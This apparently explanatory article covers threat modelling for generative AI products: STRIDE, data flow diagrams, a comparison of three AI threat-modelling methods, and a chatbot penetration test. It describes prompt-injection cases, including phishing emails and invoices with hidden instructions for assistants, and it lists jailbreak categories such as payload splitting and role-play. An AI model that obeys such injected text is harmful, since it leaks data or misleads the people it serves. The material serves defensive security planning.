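# Threat and vulnerability analysis for generative AI systems as a basis for defence planning

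## From a list of threats to a defence plan

Threat analysis identifies who or what could harm a system, and how. Vulnerability assessment determines which of those threats a particular system is exposed to and how serious each one is. Both practices grew up around operating systems, databases and office networks, well before generative AI, which produces text, images or code from a prompt. Security teams now apply them to products built on large language models, but the fit is awkward because text from a stranger can change what these products do, a weakness that most software lacks. The purpose of the analysis is to produce a defence plan, which sets out which protections to build, in what order, and which dangers to accept.

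### Four terms and one mailbox

An accounts clerk might have an assistant that reads and summarises incoming email and can send replies. A stranger could email instructions telling the assistant to reply with the last three supplier invoices. That possible event is a threat, even if nobody has tried it or it wouldn't work. The vulnerability is the weakness that would let it work. In this case, the assistant processes strangers' text together with its own instructions, and it can attach files to a reply without anyone's approval. Risk combines the likelihood that the threat succeeds with the harm it would do, so the same weakness is a small risk at a firm that publishes its invoices and a large one at a hospital. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects the harm, such as a few lines of ordinary code outside the model that hold back every reply with an attachment until the clerk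 approves it.

Attackers are already sending such messages. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. A single email contained both a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant's summary could present it as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake "priority action" that changed a vendor's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, so there is little basis for estimating how likely such attacks are.

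The standard definitions cover more than the mailbox example. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats, alongside attackers. It also divides likelihood into the chance that someone or something starts an event and the chance that the event, once started, does harm. An organisation with no database cannot suffer an attack on its database, however many attackers try. Likewise, an assistant that cannot send anything cannot mail out invoices, though it can still produce the misleading summary that Barracuda described.

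### The parts of a generative AI system

The model is only one component of the assistant, and an analyst who draws the whole assistant as a single box marked "AI" will miss most of what can go wrong with it. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces further tokens. The developer starts that sequence with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the job ("You handle the accounts mailbox; be brief"). While it runs, the application adds retrieved documents, such as earlier correspondence or a price list. Many applications also keep a memory, made up of notes from one session that go into the prompt of a later one, so a sentence that an attacker plants today may take effect next month.

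Tools are functions that the model can call, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. A model with tools is an AI agent, and it works in a loop. The model's output selects a tool, ordinary software runs the tool, the result goes back into the prompt, and the model runs again. Users and suppliers are also part of the system. The suppliers may have trained the model, collected its training data or written the plug-ins.

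Each part gives a different attacker a way in. NIST (2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning and sorts attackers by what they can control. Some can only type queries, while others can alter the training data, the model itself, or the documents, web pages or emails it will read. Altering a model takes access or money, but an attacker can place text in front of the mailbox assistant's model by sending one email.

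The step that combines all this text into a prompt should have its own box in the diagram. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, on the grounds that AI systems often fail between components, where designers assumed they had control but did not enforce it. The post gives no figures for this, but prompt injection is a good example of this kind of failure.

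### Why instructions and data run together

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the model will later read, such as an email, a web page, or a CV with a hidden line recommending the candidate for interview.

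Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. The cure for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine will never treat the visitor's text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. A language model has no separate handling for commands and content; it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how the application turns trusted instructions and outside material into a single token sequence, all of which passes through the same layers of the network. Developers can put markers around the email and add a warning that its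 contents are untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they create no hard boundary, since they are also text.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose a detector sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must decide whether the text came from the developer or from outside. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

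P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap means some error. At the input the overlap is obvious, because the word "please" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network the vectors also reflect position and context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify the same behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding one message.

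The security property in the theorem is also minimal. It requires that decisions such as whether to call a tool depend on the meaning of outside text and never on its encoding. A model that followed every injected instruction, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee from inside the model, but it does not show how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to designs that enforce separation by other means, such as a policy engine outside the model that decides which actions may go ahead. The clerk's approval step is a simple version of such a control.

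Attack success rates have fallen considerably. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the preceding model. These results reflect a real drop in the likelihood of a successful attack. But an outsider can send more than 15 emails for free, and a plan that depends on the model never failing has no other defence when it does.

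Even separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage through the values an agent passes to its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an email could state a false account number that the agent then copies into a payment request.

David C's alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that outsiders may always be able to misdirect, and to limit what it can do. The post cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger may not open the invoice folder, so the assistant may not open it while handling a stranger's email. The rule is clear, but it makes an accounts assistant far less useful,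 since much of its job is to look things up in order to answer outsiders.

### From assets to a diagram

The Amazon Web Services guide *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* organises the work around security engineer Adam Shostack's four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? In practice, answering them takes about eight steps, each of which depends on the output of the previous one.

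The team begins by listing assets, the things worth protecting. For the mailbox, these include the invoices and the suppliers' bank details, but also the clerk's ability to rely on a summary and the firm's reputation, which outgoing mail can affect. Microsoft warns in its guidance that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets like the last two, and recommends writing down at this stage what the system must never do. The team gives the list to whoever draws the system diagram, which has to show where each asset is located and where it travels.

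The drawing is a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security specialists, uses four kinds of element: processes are running programs, data stores hold information, data flows are the arrows between elements, and interactors are the people and outside services at the edges. Dotted lines called trust boundaries mark where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. The article also gives rules of thumb for spotting mistakes in the diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it, and data must pass through a process to get from a person to a disk. In the article's worked example, a sales database, the first draft shows data going into the store but nobody reading it. A designer might leave the readers out as beyond the scope of the design, but a security analysis needs to include them.

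For the mailbox assistant, the interactors are the sender, the clerk, the developer and the model's supplier. There are four processes (the mail server, the program that assembles the prompt, the model, and the program that runs the tools) and five stores (the mailbox, the documents, the memory, the system prompt and a log). The dotted line marking the trust boundary cannot separate the sender's text from the developer's instructions, because both enter the model along the same arrow and a boundary cannot run through the middle of a process. It is safer to put the model itself on the untrusted side, so that all its output crosses a boundary on its way to the tools. NIST's 2025 catalogue similarly advises treating models as untrusted components and designing the application around that.

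### Checking each element with STRIDE

The diagram gives the team a finite list of elements, and the next step is to find threats to each. The best-known aid is STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew up for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. Each category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recounts that its engineers at first checked every element against all six categories, but later noticed that some combinations make no sense. For example, nobody can elevate a data store's privileges, because a data store doesn't run at any privilege level.

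| Category | Property at stake | Elements to check | In the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Interactors, processes | A stranger poses as a known supplier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows | Someone alters the assistant's stored memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Interactors, processes, logs | No record shows whose text prompted a reply |
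| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows | A reply contains another supplier's prices |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, stores, flows | A flood of long emails uses up the model quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Processes | A stranger gains the use of the sending tool |

The analyst then works through the diagram one element at a time. The mailbox diagram has about fifteen data flows and yields 93 checks: two for each interactor, six for each process, three for each store and flow, and one extra for the log. Many take only a few seconds, and listing them all is useful because it keeps analysts from skipping the dull ones.

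Prompt injection fits STRIDE awkwardly. The malicious email arrives unaltered, possibly from a genuine address, so checks on the sender and the incoming flow can both find nothing wrong. The threat appears only at the model, as elevation of privilege, and only to an analyst who already knows that a model can take instructions from the text it reads. Hernan and colleagues met the same limit with ordinary software. Their STRIDE analysis of the sales database missed a simple attack, in which a salesperson submits a valid set of figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They found it by consulting a prepared list of known ways to interfere with a data flow. They report, without giving counts, that the method revealed a design issue in nearly every case at Microsoft, but they concede that individually safe parts may not be safe in combination.

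### From threat statements to a plan

This step produces a set of threat statements. AWS writes them to a fixed pattern that names the source, preconditions, action, impact and assets, which makes them specific enough for a tester to try out. For the mailbox, a statement would read: "An outside sender who knows the clerk's address can send a message with instructions for the assistant, which leads to a reply containing other suppliers' invoices, harming the confidentiality of the accounts."

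Testing shows which threats apply to the system as built. The team sends such messages to a copy of the assistant and records what happens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and here an attack succeeds only if an invoice leaves the mailbox. One failed attack proves little, because the same input can produce different outputs. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical desktop without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, so presumably some of the test attacks never work, however often the attacker repeats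 them. Newer models do far better, but the gap between the two settings is why the team tests the whole application instead of relying on a figure for the model alone.

Assessors then score the confirmed weaknesses, using their success rates, to decide what to fix first. The usual method combines likelihood with harm. Microsoft objects that multiplying the two fails at scale, since a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It proposes setting priority by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. The objection is sound when likelihood is measured per conversation, but it is weaker against NIST's version, which measures likelihood over a fixed period, such as the next six months, and allows the assessor to estimate how often the event will recur in that time.

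The ranked list then goes to the people who choose controls. AWS recommends at least one control to prevent each threat and one to detect it, and numbers each control so the team can see where it recurs. A control that addresses nine threats in ten is a good place to start, and limiting privileges is often such a control. For the mailbox, the approval step prevents the threat and a log of tool calls detects it. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls in the log may give early warning.

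The team records the risk that remains after that, along with the name of whoever accepts it. For the mailbox, the team might write that a hurried clerk could approve a bad reply, and that a misleading summary needs no approval. TechTarget's *Use AI threat modeling to mitigate emerging attacks* also mentions passing the risk to a third party such as an insurer. If the firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.

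The team uses the record and the threat statements to plan the next round of tests, which first checks that the controls work. It tests again whenever the system gets a new tool or a different model, or when the team learns of a new kind of attack. NIST gives another reason to repeat the work, which it calls threat shifting. Attackers respond to controls by changing their target, timing or method, so a successful defence alters the threats that the team started from.

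### Four things called frameworks

People in the field use the word "framework" for at least four kinds of document, which do different jobs in this chain:

- A procedure sets out the steps to carry out, as Shostack's four questions do.
- A threat catalogue lists known threats or attack techniques; MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of techniques used against AI systems, is one, and the OWASP list of leading risks for language model applications is another.
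- A scoring scheme turns a vulnerability into a severity score, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System does on a scale from 0 to 10.
- A set of controls lists protective measures to choose from, such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53.

STRIDE fits two of these types, because its six categories are a very short catalogue and checking them element by element is a procedure. The distinction matters most when an organisation says it has "adopted a framework". An organisation that has adopted ATLAS has a list of attack techniques, but it still needs a diagram to find out which of them can reach the mailbox.

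## Three threat modelling methods applied to one email-processing system

An analyst using STRIDE will find prompt injection only if they already know about it. Several research groups have published methods that include AI threats in the diagram, the catalogue or both. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) applies three of these methods to one company's system and compares the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP list for language model applications.

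The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for candidate methods in June 2025. They adjusted the query until it returned two papers they already knew were relevant, and the final version returned 337. They narrowed these to 137 by title and abstract, then to eight by full text. Each of the eight describes a method that works from a system's architecture and considers threats relevant to generative AI. The researchers classed four of them as methods for older kinds of machine learning and set them aside. Two of the remaining four describe the same tool, so the search found three methods for generative AI, all from 2024, and the study includes all three.

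A small or medium-sized company supplied the system, which reads customers' emails and writes each customer a tailored market report. It also extracts the contents of PDF attachments, checks for duplicate messages and prepares customer records. Microsoft's Power Platform runs the workflow, and the language models come from Azure OpenAI, a cloud service. The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed only the four processes they considered AI-assisted (although their own count of the diagram gives three) and the data flows into and out of each. They left out all the data stores.

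### How the three methods work

Ericsson security researchers developed the AI-as-a-Service framework. *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) concerns future 6G mobile networks, whose operators would offer AI capabilities to customers as a service. The analyst sorts the system's parts into four asset groups (data, models, environment and processes) and looks up the threats and mitigations for each. The lists follow STRIDE and add attacks from adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deceive trained models or extract information from them. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges. Model extraction reconstructs a model from its answers, membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion recovers information about that data.

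In the same year Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, in *ADMIn*, started from attacks instead of assets, arguing that asset lists suit the developers of AI software better than the organisations that buy it. The name stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. The analyst begins with a ready-made diagram of how a team builds and runs AI software, which has ten processes from setting requirements to monitoring after release. The analyst crosses out processes that the project lacks, adds any that are missing, and then attaches the attacks that apply to each process and its inputs and outputs. The catalogue has nine types:

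- **Dataset:** data exfiltration and data poisoning.
- **Model:** model poisoning, model extraction and policy exfiltration (working out a model's rules by querying it).
- **Input:** prompt injection, denial of service, evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts or alters what goes into or comes out of the model.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues classify ADMIn as a method for generative AI, but Kumar and colleagues tried it only on two image classifiers: an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals from photos, and software that detects potholes. Neither takes a text prompt, so prompt injection did not apply.

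ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three methods with its own software. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, set out seven steps:

1. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system in a browser, with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The software reads the assets off the finished drawing.
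4. It looks them up in three catalogues: a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency; OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate publication from the top-ten list; and MITRE ATLAS.
5. The user filters the suggestions and keeps the relevant ones.
6. The software proposes controls for the threats that the user kept.
7. Experts estimate how often the remaining harms might occur and what they would cost, and the software simulates the total loss.

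The group tried all seven steps at a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal. The software found ten assets in the architect's drawing of the system and displayed the four that bore on confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data, and the architect removed those that arise only during model training. The remaining three were leaks through the prompt, leaks through the output, and theft from the existing customer database. The list did not include wrong statements in the letters because the firm had ranked accuracy as less important, given that an adviser would read each letter.

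The cost estimates from the last step need checking, because the simulation seems to have produced losses well above the estimates entered into it. For lost customers, the inputs were zero to five events in ten years at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each, with 90% confidence. Five events at the highest cost would total only 2.5 million francs, but the software returned a "pessimistic" loss of 2.7 million, which one simulated run in five exceeded.

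### One PDF through all three

PDF processing is the most exposed of the four processes because customers' attachments go straight into it. It outputs a status message and the attachment's metadata (descriptive details about the file). A hostile sender could attach a market study with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, directing the model to misreport its contents.

Using the AI-as-a-Service framework, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned model inversion and membership inference to this process, and poisoning to both the process and the incoming attachments. The framework has no entry for data poisoning, but they identified it through STRIDE's tampering category, since someone could alter an attachment on its way in. They also noted denial of service, because an oversized file could use up expensive model computation.

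The framework has no entry for prompt injection either, and the researchers left the cell for it blank. The nearest entry is evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs "to alter model behavior or bypass intended processing logic". The white text fits that description well, but evasion usually means making a classifier assign the wrong label, as when a spammer words an email to get past a filter. An analyst thinking of evasion in that sense would look for documents that the model misreads, and could easily overlook one containing instructions that it follows.

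ADMIn explicitly lists prompt injection, which they attached to the process. They put poisoning in the same place as with the first framework and again noted denial of service. They attached data exfiltration to the outgoing metadata but not to the status message, which should contain nothing sensitive.

Using ThreatFinderAI required redrawing the system with the tool's own symbols and then translating the results back. For instance, a threat to "data ingestion" in the tool became a threat to every incoming flow. The threats identified for the PDF step were prompt injection, disclosure and denial of service at the process, disclosure at the metadata, and poisoning at both the attachments and the metadata.

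ADMIn's findings on exfiltration attacks are less useful to the company than they look, because these attacks are attempts to learn about a model's training data and the company uses models that someone else trained. Unless one of those models has been fine-tuned on customer records, an attacker who infers what was in the training data learns nothing about the company's customers. The more pressing danger is that one customer's details appear in another customer's report. The comparison counts both as sensitive information disclosure, although they need different controls.

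### Four categories found, five missed

The researchers mapped every threat to the OWASP categories and recorded where in the system each method placed it. The results below give the number of locations instead of their names.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
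| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
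| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four, which include the framework's three, so using all three methods would still leave five categories uncovered. ThreatFinderAI leads only in the number of places where it flags disclosure, although Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe its support as the broadest.

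### Why the gaps are where they are

The reasons differ by category and depend partly on what the diagrams can show and partly on what the catalogues list.

System prompt leakage is missing because the diagram does not show the system prompt. The inputs to the four processes are attachments, validated emails, authorisation data and customer records, none of which contains the developer's instructions. The model, its instructions and the surrounding code are all inside a single box, "PDF processing". The mailbox diagram showed these parts separately, so an analyst could attach this threat to a specific part.

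Improper output handling means that other software uses a model's output without checking it. An arrow labelled "attachment metadata" looks the same whether the next program stores the text or runs part of it as a command. ADMIn's catalogue has families for datasets, models and inputs but none for outputs, and its man-in-the-middle entry covers only output that an outsider alters in transit.

Data flow diagrams have the same problem with excessive agency. They show that a process writes to a store, but not what else it has permission to do or whether a person approves the action. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues treat excessive agency as mainly a human problem, related to developers' over-reliance on model output. Over-reliance is part of the problem, but listing each process's permissions beside the diagram would expose much of the excessive agency without any study of the developers.

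The researchers attribute the supply chain gap to a lack of symbols and catalogue entries for components such as third-party libraries and container images (packaged software that runs as a unit). Their scope probably contributed, because they examined only processes and arrows, which left out suppliers. Von der Assen and colleagues tell users to draw the data collection stage even for a model bought ready-trained, so a wider diagram in ThreatFinderAI might have revealed supply chain threats. Developers who trust a supplier may also dismiss a threat before anyone records it. In the pothole case, the developers accepted that interception was possible but dropped it because they trusted their cloud provider's security.

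Misinformation can arise without an attacker. The model might misread a figure in an honest customer's PDF, and the error could end up in a market report that someone acts on. ADMIn is a catalogue of attacks, so it doesn't cover such errors. STRIDE's categories also lead analysts to look for an adversary. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest marking on the diagram where faulty output could travel, who is supposed to check it, and where people might trust it too much.

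A control chosen for one threat can also protect against a threat the analysis missed. At the law firm, ThreatFinderAI proposed a manual review of the output to prevent leaks, and a reviewer might also catch a false statement. A company that limits a model's permissions because of prompt injection has also dealt with much of the model's excessive agency. But the control may not fit the unlisted threat well, since a reviewer whose job is to look for customers' names has no reason to check the market figures.

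### How much weight the comparison can bear

The study covers one system, and its results may not hold for others. For example, the blank row for excessive agency would be much more serious for an agent that can send money or run code, and the tenth category would become relevant for a system that searches a document library.

The mapping also depended on the researchers' own judgement, and they left a category blank whenever the match was unclear. That rule seems reasonable, but they applied it unevenly to the AI-as-a-Service framework, accepting tampering as a form of data poisoning but not evasion as a form of prompt injection. Another team could defend accepting evasion, and all three methods would then have covered the same four categories. The difference between three and four categories is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

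The results also depend on the choice of the OWASP list as the benchmark. A method gets credit only for threats on that list, so it gains nothing for identifying others, such as interception. The OWASP list would also have gaps if it were measured against ADMIn's nine attack types. OWASP wrote its list specifically for language model applications, whereas ADMIn is meant for all kinds of AI software. The study measures only coverage, and nobody attacked the system to test the suggested threats, so the results do not show how many of them were real.

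The five blank rows are more reliable than the ranking because they are the same for all three methods, and the diagrams and catalogues explain most of them regardless of how the results were translated. However, they apply to methods from 2024, and adding catalogue entries could fill several of them.

### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven aspects, using a six-point scale. The aspects included whether a method identified important threats, whether it led to clear mitigations and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every aspect. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve human behaviour.

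The seven developers had read a report by the researchers that described each method, listed its findings and gave its coverage of the OWASP categories. None of them had applied the methods for the study, so their effort scores are guesses about other people's work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that the low scores for human-related threats are consistent with the coverage results, but the developers had read those results, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

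The developers' ratings did not always match the methods' coverage, however. They rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats and for revealing ones they would have missed. But the framework was the only method that did not include prompt injection, which the developers named among the most valuable findings and one called "a real eye-opener". The researchers suggest that ADMIn scored lower because a third of its catalogue concerns attacks on models, which matter less to a company that doesn't build them, and because its threat descriptions are less detailed.

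ADMIn also did worse on clear mitigations and on fitting into existing work. The researchers credit it with guidance on priorities and mitigation, but its published procedure ends with a list of attacks, and Kumar and colleagues leave risk assessment to future work. When asked what would make them adopt such a method, the developers wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their ticketing system. These could determine whether anyone acts on the listed threats, although they would not identify any new ones.

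### How many listed threats people miss

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues went through each catalogue carefully. A busy team can overlook threats in its catalogue as well as threats missing from it, and studies of STRIDE on ordinary software give some idea of how often teams overlook listed threats.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system. On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 81%. Recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, averaged 36%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with access controls, and averaged 76% precision and 31% recall.

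The low recall is striking because every team had the STRIDE catalogue to work from, and the assessors counted a miss only when a team had not given a single example of an applicable entry. One team missed 2 threats and another missed 52. Extra hours didn't measurably help. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues concluded that they had no accurate sense of how much they had overlooked. This is another reason for caution about the developers' ratings, since people who find a method easy and convincing may still be missing most of the threats.

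Later results showed a lower rate of missed threats but a higher rate of incorrect ones. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, divided 110 students into 27 teams, which analysed a home monitoring system. Teams that analysed the diagram one element at a time found 62% of the threats, while teams that analysed interacting pairs of elements found 49%. About four in ten of the reported threats were wrong. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs. They did not measure misses, but precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, fell to 40% for single elements and 43% for interactions. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which the assessors accepted seven. Precision fell partly because threats without a written description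 were marked as incorrect.

Experienced people seem to make a different mistake, leaving out details that testers need. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study from the car industry, a STRIDE team documented 27 threats and got none of them wrong. But the assessors could accept only 12, because the other 15 lacked an attack scenario or a specific weakness.

None of these studies involved generative AI, most of the participants were students, and each study used its own method to decide which threats existed. The recall figures therefore can't predict what a particular company would miss. But they suggest that the coverage table overstates what analysts would find in ordinary use, because a threat gets into the plan only if the catalogue contains it and the analyst notices that it applies.

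ThreatFinderAI can help users notice threats by automatically listing every entry that matches an asset in the drawing. Von der Assen and colleagues tested whether this makes up for a lack of expertise. Four specialists had identified 44 threats to a healthcare data platform. Seven people with no security background then analysed the same platform with the tool, and four of them, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. But the tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 from the specialists, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would also have found all the relevant ones. The researchers did not report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, but they did say that users still have to remove them and that the resulting threat model needs further analysis, for example by security experts.

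## From predicted threats to tests and fixes: STRIDE-AI on a deployed chatbot

The comparison of three methods produced only lists of threats. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) also tested a threat they had predicted for one small chatbot. They attacked the chatbot, added two controls and attacked it again, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15%.

Two different methods are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani had already used the name in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) for a method that starts from the data assets of a machine learning pipeline, such as labelled training data, and matches the ways each asset can fail to STRIDE's categories. They tried it on software that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2021 one, so anyone who sees "STRIDE-AI" in an audit report should check which method the auditors used.

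### Six phases, without a retest

The 2026 framework comes with a web tool that takes an auditor through six phases and locks each phase until the auditor has finished the one before. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't spell out every handover, but their tool and case make most of them fairly clear:

1. **Scope definition.** The auditor enters basic facts about the system, including the type of model. The output is a description of what the assessment covers.
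2. **Asset discovery.** From that description, the auditor lists the system's components in five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. Each layer comes with typical routes of attack.
3. **Threat modelling.** The auditor maps how data travels to the model, looks up threats at each trust boundary in a table based on STRIDE, and draws attack trees, which show the steps that lead to an attacker's goal.
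4. **Vulnerability assessment.** The threats and the model type determine a checklist drawn from the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS. The auditor comes out with suspected weaknesses to test.
5. **Penetration testing.** Testers attack the system with permission to find out which weaknesses are real. The framework recommends Garak, a scanner that sends known attacks to a model, and a second tool for evasion.
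6. **Reporting.** The auditor turns the confirmed weaknesses and their risk scores into a list of fixes in order of priority.

The chatbot case has five steps instead of six. Its last two, mitigation and reassessment, are not on the list above, which ends with recommendations. An auditor who followed the tool would recommend fixes without knowing whether they work, so a team that adopts the framework should add a retest.

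### From a table entry to fifty prompts

The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, and looked up documents before answering questions about a company's products. Its prompt also included customers' emails. The company was fictional, and the chatbot ran in a sandbox with no real user data, although the paper calls it a deployed system.

The first step identified the prompt as a critical route of attack because untrusted emails went straight into it. The threat table, which came next, gives each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting a model past its safety training. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classified indirect prompt injection as alignment bypass and rated it a high-probability threat.

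An emailed instruction fits the table's category of alignment bypass only loosely. The table's example is a user who talks a model into producing forbidden content, whereas an emailed instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a message. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow such an instruction, because nothing about it looks illegitimate to the model. An analyst with only the table might therefore miss the threat, but the framework's list of attack routes includes indirect prompt injection under the application layer. The STRIDE-AI paper's conclusion that the method "correctly predicted" the threat therefore means that a well-known threat was on the list and turned out to apply. That is useful to a defender, but it doesn't show that the method can find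 threats nobody has listed.

To test a threat, a team has to turn it into attempts that it can count, and decide in advance what counts as success. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz assembled 50 prompts, ten in each of five categories:

- direct jailbreaks, which try to make the model drop its rules
- payload splitting, which breaks an instruction into fragments that the model puts back together
- context manipulation
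- role-play escalation
- indirect injection through retrieved documents

The researchers ran each prompt three times because the chatbot's outputs could vary, for a total of 150 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot departed from its assigned task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

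Before the fix, 75% of the indirect injections succeeded. The paper's worked example, labelled payload splitting, also arrived by email, so the categories overlap. A customer's complaint contained hidden instructions, and the chatbot replied that it had made the sender an administrator and printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. But the paper describes no tool for changing accounts and no user database connected to the chatbot, so the model may have made up both the account change and the list.

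The success criterion does not distinguish invented leaks from real ones. A defence plan needs that distinction, because a made-up password list is embarrassing but exposes no real passwords. Shi and colleagues used a stricter test on Google's Gemini models, where an attack counted only if the model correctly called a function that passed the private data to the attacker, not if it merely wrote out the call as text.

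The threat scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for impact. The product, 20, is the lowest score in the framework's critical range. An impact of 5 means a catastrophic outcome, such as a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the safety rules, so the score is based on the worst interpretation of what happened.

### Two controls added at once

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then added two controls. One strips markup, such as formatting tags, from retrieved documents. The other changes the system prompt so that each email appears between tags that identify it as a customer's text. They repeated the test, apparently with the same prompts.

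| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreaks | 70% | 10% | 60 |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 10% | 65 |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% | 65 |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% | 65 |
| Payload splitting | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| All attempts | 80% | 15% | 65 |

The study doesn't show which control accounts for the fall, because it gives no results for either one alone. It credits the tags with stopping the attack in the worked example, but the hidden instructions in that email used their own markup, so stripping that markup might have been enough.

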